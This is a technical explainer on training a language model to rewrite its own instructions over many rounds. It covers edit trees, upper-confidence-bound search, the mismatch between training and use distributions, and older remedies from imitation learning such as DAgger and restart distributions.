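# Training a self-editing language model on contexts from its own earlier edits

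## How a model edits its own context over many rounds

A large language model's output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and on its context, the text it receives when it is used, such as instructions, examples, notes and the question. Changing the weights takes data, computing time and access to them, while changing the context only requires rewriting text. Better instructions can raise a model's accuracy by several percentage points. People first did this rewriting by hand, but more recently researchers have used language models to do it. Given a model's results under one set of instructions, the language model proposes another set.

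Most of these systems rely on the model's existing skill at rewriting. Chen and colleagues (2026) train that skill directly in *Learning to Self-Evolve* (LSE). On a database task, a small model trained with LSE revised instructions more effectively than GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, two of the leading commercial models of 2025. In use, an editor works for many rounds and after the first reads contexts that its own edits produced, but the simplest training would show it only the original, human-written context. LSE and several related systems therefore store earlier edited contexts and use them as starting points in training.

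### The terms

LSE trains its editor by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries something, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. It is given no correct answers to copy. In the usual vocabulary, set out in *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), an agent observes a state at each step, chooses an action, and receives a reward and a new state. The agent's policy assigns a probability to every action available in a given state, and the agent draws its action from those probabilities. With a language model, the policy is the model itself, and *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) uses "policy" and "model" interchangeably.

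Whoever sets up the problem chooses how much text counts as one action. Both of those works treat a single token (a word or piece of a word) as the action and all the text before it as the state. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) treats the complete response as one action, and so does LSE. In LSE, the state is a context plus a record of how well the model doing the tasks performed with it. The editing policy's action is one complete rewrite of that context, called a self-edit. Its reward is the average result on a fixed set of problems after the edit minus the average before it.

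If the process ends after one state, one action and one reward, the problem is a contextual bandit. Kevin Murphy's overview, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), gives two examples, picking an advertisement for the web page someone has open and picking a treatment for a patient. In a bandit problem, the choice does not affect the next state. For example, the advertisement one visitor sees does not determine which page the next visitor opens. LSE trains its editor on single edits, as a bandit problem, but when the editor is used, each rewrite becomes part of the next state it receives.

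An action model solves tasks using the current context, and a second model, the editing policy, rewrites that context. In the main experiments, both are versions of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba with four billion weights. Training changes only the editing policy's weights, while the action model's weights stay fixed throughout. After training, the editing policy's weights are fixed too, so anything the two models learn about a new task has to be stored as text in the context.

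The editor and the model that uses the edited context need not be versions of the same model. Chen and colleagues also used the trained editor with Arctic-Text2SQL-R1-7B, a larger model that other researchers had already specialised for database queries. Average accuracy rose from 57.7% to 64.4% with no further training of either model. The gain ranged from 3.5 to 11.5 points, depending on the database.

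### One round

BIRD, the benchmark where LSE gains most, tests how well a model turns plain-English questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Chen and colleagues used five of its databases, on subjects from toxicology to Formula 1, and limited each run of editing to one database. The action model's prompt opens with a short description of the task, the name of the database software (SQLite), and the schema, which lists the tables, their columns and the links between them. The editor may change only the instructions field that follows this fixed material.

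In each round, the action model answers ten randomly drawn problems using the current context. The system then compiles the results into a summary that includes the action model's full reasoning. The editing policy receives this summary, the current prompt, and the same request each round, which is to rewrite the instructions to improve accuracy while keeping them concise, avoiding advice that fits only one question, and leaving the output format unchanged. Within those limits, it can add anything that might help, such as rules of thumb, facts about the database, examples, or warnings. The editing policy writes out its reasoning and then gives the new instructions.

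The new text goes into the instruction field, and the action model answers each of the 50 problems in the holdout set eight times. The average over all 400 answers is the new context's holdout score. The holdout set stays the same for the whole run. Nearly all of the computing goes into measurement, because an evaluation run of 25 rounds produces about 10,000 holdout answers and only 250 answers that the editor can learn from. Every method under comparison gets the same batches of ten problems in the same order, so no editor benefits from a luckier draw.

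### From one sentence to a page of rules

The seed context, the human-written one from which editing begins, has a single sentence in its instruction field. For BIRD it tells the model to "return only a single valid SQLite SQL statement" between answer tags. Nothing in it concerns the particular database. One of the five, Codebase, holds the posts, comments and users of an online forum. There the trained editor's best instructions had grown into a numbered list of ten items, most with sub-points of their own. Some of the advice, in paraphrase:

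- To connect a post with its author, match `posts.OwnerUserId` to `users.Id`, and do not mistake the person who last edited the post for its owner.
- To get the year out of a date, use the function `strftime`. "Never use YEAR() -- SQLite does not support it."
- If a question asks whether something is "well-finished", check whether its `ClosedDate` is empty.
- To find the youngest user, look up the minimum age in a subquery instead of sorting by age and taking the top row.

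Some of this is general advice on SQL, but much of it is knowledge about one database that the action model would otherwise have to work out again for each question. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is why editing helps more on BIRD than on their other benchmark, MMLU-Redux, a cleaned-up collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The questions within each MMLU-Redux subject are deliberately varied, so solving one econometrics problem may not help with the next.

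The instructions for anatomy, one of the MMLU-Redux subjects, also grew, from a sentence about the answer format to fourteen items, more than half of them facts. Not all of these facts are correct. According to one item on spinal cord injuries, the brainstem controls breathing and the cervical cord, the part in the neck, has no role. The rhythm of breathing does come from the brainstem, but the nerve cells that drive the diaphragm are in the cervical cord, and a complete injury above them leaves a person unable to breathe unaided. Presumably the rule helped with some question in a batch. Once it is in the instructions, every edit that builds on them starts with the mistake, and the editor has only its own knowledge to catch it.

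The editor's job changes between round 1 and round 20. In round 1, it reads one bland sentence and a list of elementary failures, and almost any sensible addition helps. By round 20, it reads a page of rules, some good and some doubtful, along with the failures those rules did not prevent, and it has to decide which rules to keep, cut or correct.

### Chains and trees

The simplest way to run many rounds is a linear chain, in which each round edits the context that the previous round produced and can't return to an earlier one. The editor is instructed to reason about "the history of the model's behavior across iterations", but its prompt template has fields only for the current prompt and a summary of recent performance. If an edit deleted a useful rule, the editor would have to rediscover it from new failures.

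In one run on BIRD's Card Games database, a sequence of bad edits lowered the chain's average accuracy from 56% to below 30%. The accuracy never recovered, because every later edit built on the damaged text.

LSE instead keeps an edit tree. Each context is a node, linked to the context it came from, with the seed context at the root. A node stores the context, the action model's results under it, its holdout score, and the number of times the search has visited it. In each round, the search picks one node from anywhere in the tree, the editor edits its context, and the result is added as a new child. A bad edit stays in the tree but wastes only about a round, because the search doesn't have to build on it. On Card Games, the search did go back to higher-scoring ancestors. Each round uses a new batch of problems, so the editor sees different failures when the search returns to a node.

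### Which node to edit next

Always editing the best-scoring context so far would also prevent a collapse, but that context may not improve any further, while one that scores a point or two lower might. LSE uses an upper-confidence-bound rule to choose which context to edit. The rule comes from the study of the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces a row of slot machines, each with its own unknown average payout, and has to divide plays between machines that have paid well (exploitation) and machines barely tried (exploration).

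Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, gave the rule its best-known form. At play number $t$, choose the machine $i$ with the highest value of

$$\bar r_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_i}}$$

where $\bar r_i$ is the machine's average payout so far, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $n_i$ is the number of times the gambler has played it. The first term favours machines that have done well. The second is a margin for uncertainty, wide enough that the machine's true average very probably lies below the sum of the two. Each play of a machine shrinks its own margin. Meanwhile $\ln t$ keeps growing, so the margins of neglected machines creep upward until one of them wins a turn. The gambler thus plays a machine either because it has paid well or because the evidence is still too thin to rule out that it would.

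In an edit tree, nodes take the place of the machines, the holdout score replaces the average payout, and $n_i$ counts visits to the node. The analogy is loose because slot machines don't change with play and their number is fixed, whereas the tree gains a node every round and each visit yields a new context with its own score. The rule's mathematical guarantee is also of little use at this scale. Auer and colleagues proved that over $n$ plays, a machine whose average payout is $\Delta$ below the best is played at most about $8\ln n/\Delta^2$ times on average. For a shortfall of 10 percentage points and 25 rounds, that bound is more than 2,500 plays, a hundred times as many as the run contains.

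The rule also needs a convention for new nodes, because LSE's printed version starts them at zero visits, which makes the second term divide by zero. *UCB Revisited* (Auer and Ortner, 2011) gives the usual fix, which is to play every machine once before applying the formula. If LSE's search likewise had to pick any unvisited node at once, it would become the linear chain, because each round adds one node and that node would always be the only unvisited one. LSE's tree search does return to ancestors, so in practice it must give new nodes a finite margin. Counting the holdout test as a node's first visit would achieve this.

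Even then, the weight on the second term matters a great deal. Suppose a new node counts as having one visit, and an older node that the search has edited once counts as having two. At round 10, under the formula above, the older node would need a lead of about 63 percentage points in holdout score to win, so the search would still follow the newest edit almost every time. Replacing the formula's $\sqrt{2}$ with 0.1 reduces the required lead to four or five points. Auer and colleagues ran their experiments for 100,000 plays, which is long enough for the required lead to shrink, but a search of 25 rounds needs it to be small from the start.

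### How much the tree helps

Chen and colleagues compared the chain with the tree using plain Qwen3-4B-Instruct as both the untrained editor and the action model. The table shows average accuracy over the five BIRD databases and the ten MMLU-Redux subjects, with the seed context and the LSE-trained editor for comparison.

| Benchmark | Seed context | Untrained editor, chain | Untrained editor, tree | Trained editor, tree |
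|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD | about 57% | 59.8% | 62.2% | 67.3% |
| MMLU-Redux | 67.6% | 69.0% | 71.2% | 73.3% |

With the same editor and the same number of rounds, the tree nearly doubled the gain from editing on BIRD and more than doubled it on MMLU-Redux. Training the editor then roughly doubled the gain with the tree on BIRD. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, editing contexts for the same action model, reached 65.2% and 64.5% on BIRD.

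The figures for chain and tree are the best holdout scores that each run reached in its 25 rounds. This favors the chain, because a chain that collapses keeps its best score from before the collapse and is penalized only for the rounds it wasted afterwards. Using the last context instead would give a far worse result, as in the Card Games run. Taking the best of 25 scores also slightly inflates every method's result, because the action model samples its answers and chance alone can move a single holdout score by about two points. The tree's advantage is not much larger than that, though it is an average over several domains and appears on both benchmarks.

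The evidence for letting the search return to earlier contexts is stronger than the evidence for using an upper confidence bound to choose among them. The comparison doesn't include a search that simply returns to the best context so far. GEPA, a 2025 prompt optimiser that keeps a set of prompts with strengths on different problems, scored slightly higher than the upper-confidence-bound tree with the same untrained model writing the edits, reaching 62.8% on BIRD and 73.0% on MMLU-Redux, although it also produces its edits differently. The comparison of chain and tree covers only the untrained editor. A trained editor might make fewer bad edits and so have less need to return to earlier contexts.

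## Why training only on the seed context falls short

An editing policy needs contexts to start from during training. Using only the seed context takes the least compute, because the seed exists before any editing and each training step needs only one edit and one score. But in a linear chain of 25 rounds, only the first edit starts from the seed context.

### The mismatch defined

Write $s$ for a state, $c$ for the context in it, $\bar R(c)$ for that context's holdout score, and $f$ for the editing policy, which reads $s$ and writes a new context $c'$. The average gain from one edit in state $s$ is

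$$g_f(s) = \mathbb{E}_{c' \sim f(\cdot \mid s)}\big[\bar R(c')\big] - \bar R(c).$$

Training on single edits maximises this gain averaged over starting states, where $\mu(s)$ is the probability that a training step starts from $s$:

$$J_\mu(f) = \sum_s \mu(s)\, g_f(s).$$

Seed-only training puts all the weight of $\mu$ on states that contain the seed context $c_0$. These states vary a little, because the action model answers a new batch of problems each time, which changes the record, and because the database schema in the fixed part of the prompt differs between databases. But the instructions that the editor has to improve are always the same sentence.

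Now let the editor work for $T$ rounds, and let $p_t(s)$ be the probability that round $t$ starts from state $s$. The state distribution in use is

$$d_f(s) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t(s).$$

The mismatch is between $\mu$, the distribution of seed contexts, and $d_f$, the distribution of contexts the editor $f$ encounters over $T$ rounds. In a chain, the seed context makes up $1/T$ of $d_f$, or 4% over 25 rounds. The editor's own edits produce the other contexts, so $d_f$ depends on the editor. It therefore cannot be specified before training, and it shifts as training changes the editor.

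For a chain, $d_f$ is also the right distribution to average over. The final score minus the seed's score is the sum of the gains along the way, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\bar R(c_T)\big] - \bar R(c_0) = T \cdot J_{d_f}(f).$$

The seed-only objective measures only the first term of that sum. The full objective in *Learning to Self-Evolve* gives the first edit slightly more weight than that sum does, because it adds up the holdout scores of all the contexts in the run and an early gain raises every later score. Over 25 rounds, the first edit's gain counts 25 times, the second's 24 times, and so on down to one. The first edit then accounts for 25/325 of the total weight, or about 8%.

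Seed-only training is the extreme case of a mismatch between the states a policy trains on and the states it reaches in use. Varied starting states don't remove this mismatch if something other than the policy produced them. In *Agentic-TTT* (2026), a policy works through a stream of queries and decides when the model should pause to train itself further. During training, an oracle advances the stream, which exposes the policy to many different accumulated states. In use, the policy advances the stream itself, and its choices may lead to states that the oracle's choices did not.

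### What the gradient leaves out

A policy-gradient method changes the editor's weights $\psi$ in whatever direction raises the average reward. For single edits the gradient is

$$\nabla_\psi J_\mu = \sum_s \mu(s)\; \mathbb{E}_{c' \sim f_\psi(\cdot \mid s)}\Big[\big(\bar R(c') - \bar R(c)\big)\, \nabla_\psi \log f_\psi(c' \mid s)\Big].$$

Each state's term is multiplied by $\mu(s)$, so if training never starts from a state, that state's term is zero however badly the editor behaves there. Training only on the seed context therefore doesn't correct an editor that would ruin a good set of instructions at round 10.

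How much this matters depends on whether states share parameters. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) first analyses a policy stored as a table, with separate parameters for every state. The derivative for an action in a given state is then proportional to how often training visits that state, so the policy keeps its initial probabilities in unvisited states. A table-based editor trained only on the seed would therefore still be untrained on the contexts it meets from round 2 onward. A language model uses the same weights for every input, so an update computed on the seed context also changes how it edits later contexts. Whether that change helps or hurts depends on how the training generalises, which training only on the seed doesn't measure.

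Rarely visited states have a milder form of the same problem. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, wrote that the usual objective is "insensitive to policy improvement at unlikely states", even where such improvement is necessary for a near-optimal result. Their smallest example has two states, and the learner initially spends 20% of its time in the first. What it learns in the second makes it more likely to stay there. Its share of time in the first state falls as low as one part in ten million, and its average reward stays nearly flat for a long time. They proposed drawing starting states from a more even "restart distribution", which is roughly what sampling from an edit tree does.

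Theorists put a number on the gap with the distribution mismatch coefficient, which Agarwal and colleagues define as

$$\max_s \frac{d(s)}{\mu(s)}.$$

Here $d(s)$ is usually the share of time that the best policy, rather than the one in training, spends in state $s$. A small coefficient means that training covers the states a good policy visits. According to *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* (2022), the coefficient is finite only if $\mu$ gives some weight to every state that $d$ does. With seed-only training, it is infinite whenever the best editor makes more than one edit.

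An infinite coefficient means that the theorem gives no guarantee, not that training will fail. Strictly applied, the coefficient would also be infinite for training from a pool, because a new run will almost never reproduce a stored page of rules word for word. Both methods therefore rely on generalisation, but a seed-trained editor has to generalise from a single sentence to a page of rules, while a pool-trained editor only has to generalise from some pages of rules to others.

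### An invented example with two editors

Suppose editor A raises the score by 5 points when it edits the seed context, but lowers it by 2 each time it edits a context it has already edited. Editor B raises the score by 3 points on the seed and by 1 on any edited context. These numbers are invented, and real gains would vary from edit to edit. Over a chain of edits, the scores relative to the seed change as follows.

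| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editor A | +5 | +3 | +1 | −1 | −3 |
| Editor B | +3 | +4 | +5 | +6 | +7 |

Seed-only training uses only the first column, so it favors A by 2 points, but after five rounds B is 10 points ahead. If a share $p$ of all edits starts from the seed, A gains an average of $7p - 2$ points per edit and B gains $2p + 1$, so A is the better editor only when $p$ is above 60%. In a five-round chain, only the first edit starts from the seed, so $p$ is 20% and B is the better editor.

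Suppose both editors instead use a tree search that always edits the best context so far. A's first edit scores +5. Each later edit of that context scores only +3, so the search discards it, and A ends at +5 after four rounds without improvement. B still ends at +7. The search cuts the difference between the editors from 10 points to 2 without making A any better at editing its own work. With real, noisy edits, A would also occasionally score higher by chance, and the search would keep those results.

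Chen and colleagues report the best score of a run, which hides the problem in the same way even without a tree, because A's best score in the chain is also +5. To identify an editor like A, one would need to measure the average gain of its edits at each depth, including edits the search abandoned.

The editor whose chain collapsed on the Card Games database had no training in editing. Its failure shows that edits to edited contexts can do a lot of damage, but it isn't evidence about what seed-only training does, even though the collapse looks like editor A's work.

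### How edited contexts differ from the seed

Improving a long list of rules requires a different approach from improving a single sentence. The seed sentence contains no advice on the subject, so an editor can do well by ignoring it and writing a new page of rules. Doing the same at round 10 would discard the advice accumulated over nine rounds. Training only on the seed can't discourage this, because replacing the seed loses no advice.

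The failures in the performance record also change, because the rules themselves may cause some of them. For example, the false statement about breathing in the anatomy instructions could lead to wrong answers. An editor trained only on records from the seed context gets no practice tracing a wrong answer back to a bad instruction.

Later edits also have less left to gain. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Learning Enables Generalizable Test-Time Adaptation*, trained a model to edit harnesses, the programs that organise a language model's calls and tools. They tested it on Reasoning Gym, a collection of puzzle and calculation tasks, starting from a seed harness that asks the model once. With questions in varied formats, the average score on the problems used for selection rose from 0.38 with the seed harness to 0.69 after the trained editor's first revision, but only to 0.74 after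 its fifth. The first edit typically let the model write and run code, a large improvement that an editor can make only once.

When an edited context is already good, then, the right move may be a small correction or no change. Gains drop more steeply in some settings than in others. In Zhang and colleagues' question-answering experiments, the first revision brought only a third to two thirds of the ten-round gain. The seed harness there already searched for documents in two steps and had several parts to refine, which may explain some of the difference, but the two settings also differed in training and selection.

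Some training sets have no variety in their starting points. Jiang, Lupu and Bachrach (2025), in *Bootstrapping Task Spaces for Self-Improvement*, trained a model on machine-learning competitions in which every task began from the same empty Python script. They converted the starting programs into vectors that place similar code close together. The ordinary training set was a single point, while starting points taken from the model's own earlier attempts spread out around it.

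### When the mismatch does little harm

Chen and colleagues cite the mismatch as their reason for drawing starting states from edit trees, but they did not train a seed-only editor for comparison. Whether the mismatch hurts performance in a given system depends on how many rounds the editor runs, how well its skill generalises, and how often the search returns to the seed.

An editor that makes only one round of edits does not have this mismatch. The editor in *Harness-R1* (2026) reads the failures of a model running in its original harness and writes one patch. It never revises that patch, so it does not need training on edited harnesses. Across twenty model configurations not used in its training, its patches raised success rates by an average of 7 percentage points.

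An editor that generalises well can overcome the mismatch over many rounds. In one of Zhang and colleagues' question-answering runs, all 320 training examples started from the seed harness. The researchers then let the editor revise its own harnesses for ten rounds on MuSiQue, a benchmark not used in training. After a single revision of the seed, 15% of answers were correct on average, compared with 14% for the seed. After ten rounds, 27% were correct. A second editor, trained with the same settings but on harnesses from its own revision runs, finished with nearly the same scores.

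This is the best direct evidence that seed-only training can be enough, but selection helped. Each round generated eight candidate revisions and continued from the one that scored best on 64 questions, so an editor that often damages its own work could still make progress if one of its eight attempts was good. Anyone who judged this editor on MuSiQue by its first edit would have dismissed it. The gain on the seed can therefore also make an editor look worse than it is, the opposite of the problem with editor A.

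Models that retry a single problem face a similar mismatch, though the results for them conflict. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, trained a model to answer mathematics problems in one attempt, then told it to try again after each wrong answer. In about 70% of the cases it never solved, it gave the same wrong answer five times in a row. They attribute this to reinforcement learning, which concentrates probability on a few outputs and so makes repetition more likely. Including the retries in training raised the success rate by up to 14%. An editor that failed in the same way would propose the same rewrite whatever its current context contained.

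*Multi-turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion with the same base model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems. Training with retries gave no clear advantage when the model had eight turns, and made it worse at answering in one. Liu, Song and colleagues also object that earlier work let the retry-trained model answer in sequence, while the comparison model made independent attempts and so was never told that an answer was wrong.

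Their own test has a weakness, though, because they ran it at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most probable next token. Eight independent attempts should therefore be nearly identical. The model trained on single attempts scored about the same with eight turns as with eight independent attempts, which would mean that its retries fixed very little. On this reading, that model was also a poor reviser, and training with retries did not correct this on problems this easy.

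The mismatch also shrinks when the search keeps returning to the seed. If a system made every edit from the seed and kept the best result, seed-only training would match its use exactly, but the system would lose the gains from building on earlier edits. Zhang and colleagues generated 80 independent revisions of the seed harness, as many as a ten-round run produces. On MuSiQue, the best of the 80 reached 24%, even though the researchers picked it using the test questions themselves, while the average ten-round run ended at 27%. However, the ten-round runs also got fresh feedback on each new harness.

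### Other gaps between training and use

Unfamiliar tasks are a separate problem from unfamiliar contexts. Chen and colleagues trained their question-answering editor on one collection of exam questions, SuperGPQA, and tested it on another, MMLU-Redux. In the first round of the test, the editor faces a new subject but still works from the familiar seed context. In round 10 of a run, its context is new even if it trained on the subject. Training on more varied tasks would help with unfamiliar subjects, but it would not expose the editor to contexts made up of rules it wrote itself. The tasks also come from outside, so the editor's behavior doesn't change them, whereas its contexts depend on its earlier edits.

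The phrase "training–inference mismatch" usually refers to a different problem, which Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) study in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. Systems for reinforcement learning on language models tend to generate text with one program and compute gradients with another. Both programs load the same weights, but they order and round their arithmetic differently, so they assign different probabilities to the same token. The effect is worst in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their sub-networks, because a tiny numerical difference can change which sub-networks the token passes through. Training can then become unstable or collapse.

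The standard remedy multiplies each token's contribution to the gradient by the ratio of the two probabilities. *RTPO* (2026) describes a related error in long conversations, where the model generates text from a shortened history but the training software computes probabilities from the full one. In both cases, the two calculations give different probabilities for a token the model has already produced. Yu and colleagues note that their ratio corrects the probability of the next token given the text before it, but leaves the distribution of that earlier text unchanged. For an editor, the earlier text includes the context it has to rewrite. Even if the two programs computed identical probabilities, an editor trained only on the seed context would not see a page of rules until it was in use.

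## Distribution shift in sequential decisions and its older remedies

Machine learning usually assumes that training and test inputs come from the same source and that the model's predictions don't affect its later inputs. This is reasonable for a program that reads handwritten digits, because its answer doesn't affect which digit comes next. But in a sequence of decisions, each action changes the next input. A steering program trained on recordings of a good driver has mostly seen the road from the middle of the lane. If it drifts towards the edge, it gets views that the recordings hardly contain, steers worse, and drifts further.

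The editor's mismatch between training and use is one case of a general problem called distribution shift. Researchers in robotics and reinforcement learning worked out how much damage it can do, and how to limit it, long before anyone trained language models to edit their own instructions.

### How small errors compound

The best-known analysis concerns imitation learning, in which a learner trains to copy an expert's recorded actions. Suppose a task has $T$ steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and that in the states the expert visits, the learner's action differs from the expert's with an average probability of $\varepsilon$ per step. If $J(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of the learner and $J(\pi^*)$ that of the expert, then, as Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain,

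$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

To see where the square comes from, let $\varepsilon_t$ be the error rate at step $t$, so that the $\varepsilon_t$ add up to $T\varepsilon$. Until its first mistake, the learner has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in states like those in the recordings. The chance that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon_t$. After that, the recordings guarantee nothing, and in the worst case the learner pays the full cost of 1 at every remaining step. The expected extra cost is at most

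$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t \;=\; T^2\varepsilon.$$

With an error rate of 1% and 20 steps, the bound is 4. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the total would be $T\varepsilon$, or 0.2. Doubling the number of steps doubles this total to 0.4 but quadruples the bound to 16.

The extra cost reaches 4 only if all the errors fall on the first step, so that 20% of runs go wrong immediately and stay wrong. With an error rate of 1% at every step, the sum above is 2.1. Ross and colleagues also cite a sequence-prediction problem where the same numbers give about 1.9 expected mistakes, which is still more than nine times the linear figure.

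The penalty is smaller when mistakes are easy to undo. Suppose an expert who took over after one wrong action could always limit that action's extra cost to $u$. Ross and colleagues prove that the learner's extra cost is then at most $uT\varepsilon$, provided $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in the states the learner itself visits. In the example, this bound is 0.2 if $u$ is 1 and 0.6 if $u$ is 3, but 4 again if one mistake can ruin all 20 steps.

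In self-editing, replacing the linear chain with an edit tree works like lowering $u$, because it reduces the harm from a bad edit without making bad edits less likely.

### DAgger and AggreVaTe

The bound with $u$ in it requires a low error rate in the learner's own states, and those states depend on the learner. Ross and colleagues' algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), handles this by alternating between running the learner and training it:

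1. Record the expert doing the task, and train a first policy on the recordings.
2. Run the current policy and save the states it visits.
3. Ask the expert what it would have done in each of those states.
4. Add these labelled states to all the earlier data, train a new policy on the whole collection, and return to step 2.

At the end, DAgger keeps the policy that does best in validation. For the steering program, the second step produces views from the edge of the road, and the third supplies the action that leads back to the middle. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-driving game and Super Mario Bros., and it outperformed earlier approaches on both.

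In an optional variant, the expert takes some of the actions in step 2, because an early policy may reach states that a better one never would. The expert's share of the actions must shrink quickly from one iteration to the next. According to Ross and colleagues, the simple version, in which the expert acts only in the first iteration, often works best.

DAgger's guarantee concerns the best policy it finds. After a number of iterations roughly proportional to $uT$, at least one of its policies has an expected cost of at most

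$$J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon_N + O(1),$$

where $\varepsilon_N$ is the lowest average error that any single policy of the allowed kind could achieve on all the states collected over $N$ iterations. The cost grows linearly with $T$, but the 0.2 in the example isn't directly comparable. The collected states are more varied than the expert's own, so $\varepsilon_N$ may be well above 1%, and over only 20 steps the constant hidden in $O(1)$ could matter more than the main term.

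The proof also assumes unlimited data in each iteration and a strongly convex training loss, meaning one that curves upwards everywhere and has a single lowest point. With limited data, the number of iterations needed grows with $T^2$. Neural networks don't satisfy the convexity condition, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them, though DAgger is still a sensible procedure. DAgger also needs the expert to be available throughout training to label whatever states the learner reaches.

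DAgger also treats every disagreement with the expert as equally bad. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, give the example of a car driving near a cliff. Once the car has gone over the edge, the expert's advice is always to go straight, which is very easy to imitate, so a learner that minimizes only the number of disagreements might learn to drive off the cliff.

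Their algorithm AggreVaTe scores actions by their consequences instead. It runs the learner up to a random step, tries one action, and lets the expert finish the task. The total cost from that point on becomes the training signal for the action. Each run yields one such example, whereas DAgger gets a label for every step. AggreVaTe can also overrate actions, because it scores them with the expert taking over afterward. For example, it may send the learner down a narrow cliff road that only the expert can manage, even when a longer, safer road is available.

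### When the horizon penalty disappears

For years, the $T^2$ bound was a reason to prefer interactive methods such as DAgger to plain imitation of recordings. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that under fairly common conditions the error of plain imitation doesn't grow quadratically with $T$.

They count mistakes by run instead of by step. Let $\rho$ be the probability that the learner and expert choose different actions anywhere in a run, and let $R$ be the largest total reward a run can bring. A run loses reward only if the two disagree, and then at most $R$, so the expected loss is at most $R\rho$. The probability $\rho$ is the same whether the learner or the expert is in control, because both visit the same states until they first disagree. Training on the expert's recordings can therefore limit $\rho$ in the learner's own runs too.

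Foster and colleagues show that this works if the learner trains with the logarithmic loss, the standard loss for language models, which penalises a low probability on the expert's action. For an expert that always acts the same way in the same state, and a learner that chooses from a finite set $\Pi$ of policies that includes the expert, the loss after $n$ recorded runs is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than

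$$\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

This formula depends on the number of steps only through $R$, which grows with the number of steps if every step earns a reward. With a million candidate policies and 95% confidence, 14,000 recordings bring the bound down to 1% of $R$. If each of 20 steps can earn up to 1 point, that is a loss of at most 0.2 points.

The older bound remains correct. A 1% error rate per step over 20 steps can mean mistakes in anywhere from 1% to 20% of runs, and the older bound covers the worst case of 20%. The new bound directly limits the share of runs with a mistake. In simulated walking and in an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that the learner's shortfall relative to the maximum reward did not grow as tasks got longer. Their results for text generation were similar but less clear-cut.

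Two of the conditions matter especially. The policy has to use the same parameters at every step, as a language model does. With separate parameters for each step, the quadratic penalty returns and DAgger can reduce it. The expert also has to be deterministic. If it acts randomly and every step earns a reward, the number of recordings needed can again grow with the square of the number of steps, unless the expert's choices vary little in value or mistakes are easy to recover from. Foster and colleagues add that interactive training probably does help in practice, for reasons the theory doesn't yet cover, such as the lack of any available policy that matches the expert's behavior exactly.

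The result doesn't justify training on the seed context alone. Foster and colleagues' learner is trained on complete expert runs, so its data include the states the expert reaches at step 10 or 20. Seed-only training is more like training on only the first step of each run. A closer parallel to their learner would be an editor trained on full records of someone else's good editing runs.

### Restart distributions

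Such records would need an expert editor, and self-editing has none, because nobody knows the best way to rewrite a given page of rules. Copying a stronger model might not help either, since the trained editor already outperformed GPT-5 on BIRD. However, the developers can score any edit and start from any context they have stored.

Reinforcement learning from a restart distribution uses these two things. Kakade and Langford define a restart distribution $\mu$ as a distribution chosen by the designer, from which the learner can draw its next state. They note that this assumes much more than ordinary experience, in which an agent must follow one path without going back. Restarting can be very hard to arrange for a robot, but an editor only has to load a text file.

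One of their examples shows why restarts help. An agent starts at one end of a row of 50 states and earns a reward only at the other end. Two of its three actions move it backwards. If it chooses at random, it needs about $10^{15}$ steps on average to reach the goal, and until then it gets no reward to learn from. If some runs start near the goal, it can learn the last few moves first. Agarwal and colleagues proved that in a similar chain, even the exact gradient shrinks exponentially with the chain's length for policies unlikely to move forwards, so a lack of data is only part of the problem. An editor is better off than this agent because it receives a score after every edit.

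The guarantees depend on the distribution mismatch coefficient from the previous section, here called the coverage ratio. Let $\varepsilon$ now stand for the average improvement still available in the training states, meaning how much the best action there would add to the final result if the current policy carried on afterwards. In a simplified form for runs of $T$ rounds, the current policy's shortfall is then at most

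$$T \cdot \varepsilon \cdot \max_s \frac{d^*(s)}{\mu(s)}.$$

The last factor is the coverage ratio, where $d^*(s)$ is the best policy's share of rounds in state $s$. It is needed because a low average can hide a large weakness in a state that training rarely samples. The table shows an invented example in which a good editor works through a chain of 25 rounds. It groups the contexts by age and compares three ways of drawing starting points for training.

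| Contexts | Share of rounds in use | Seed-only training | Mostly seed | Equal thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 4% | 100% | 80% | 33% |
| From rounds 2–10 | 36% | 0% | 15% | 33% |
| From rounds 11–25 | 60% | 0% | 5% | 33% |
| Coverage ratio | | infinite | 12 | 1.8 |

Suppose training stops when the available improvement averages 0.1 points per edit. With the mostly-seed mixture, late contexts make up a twentieth of the training data, so if all the available improvement is in those contexts, edits there could be 2 points worse than they should be. Late contexts fill 60% of the rounds in use, so the average loss could be 1.2 points per edit, or 30 points over the run. With equal thirds, the same calculation gives 4.5 points over the run. These are worst cases, since the remaining weakness may not be concentrated in the group that training samples least.

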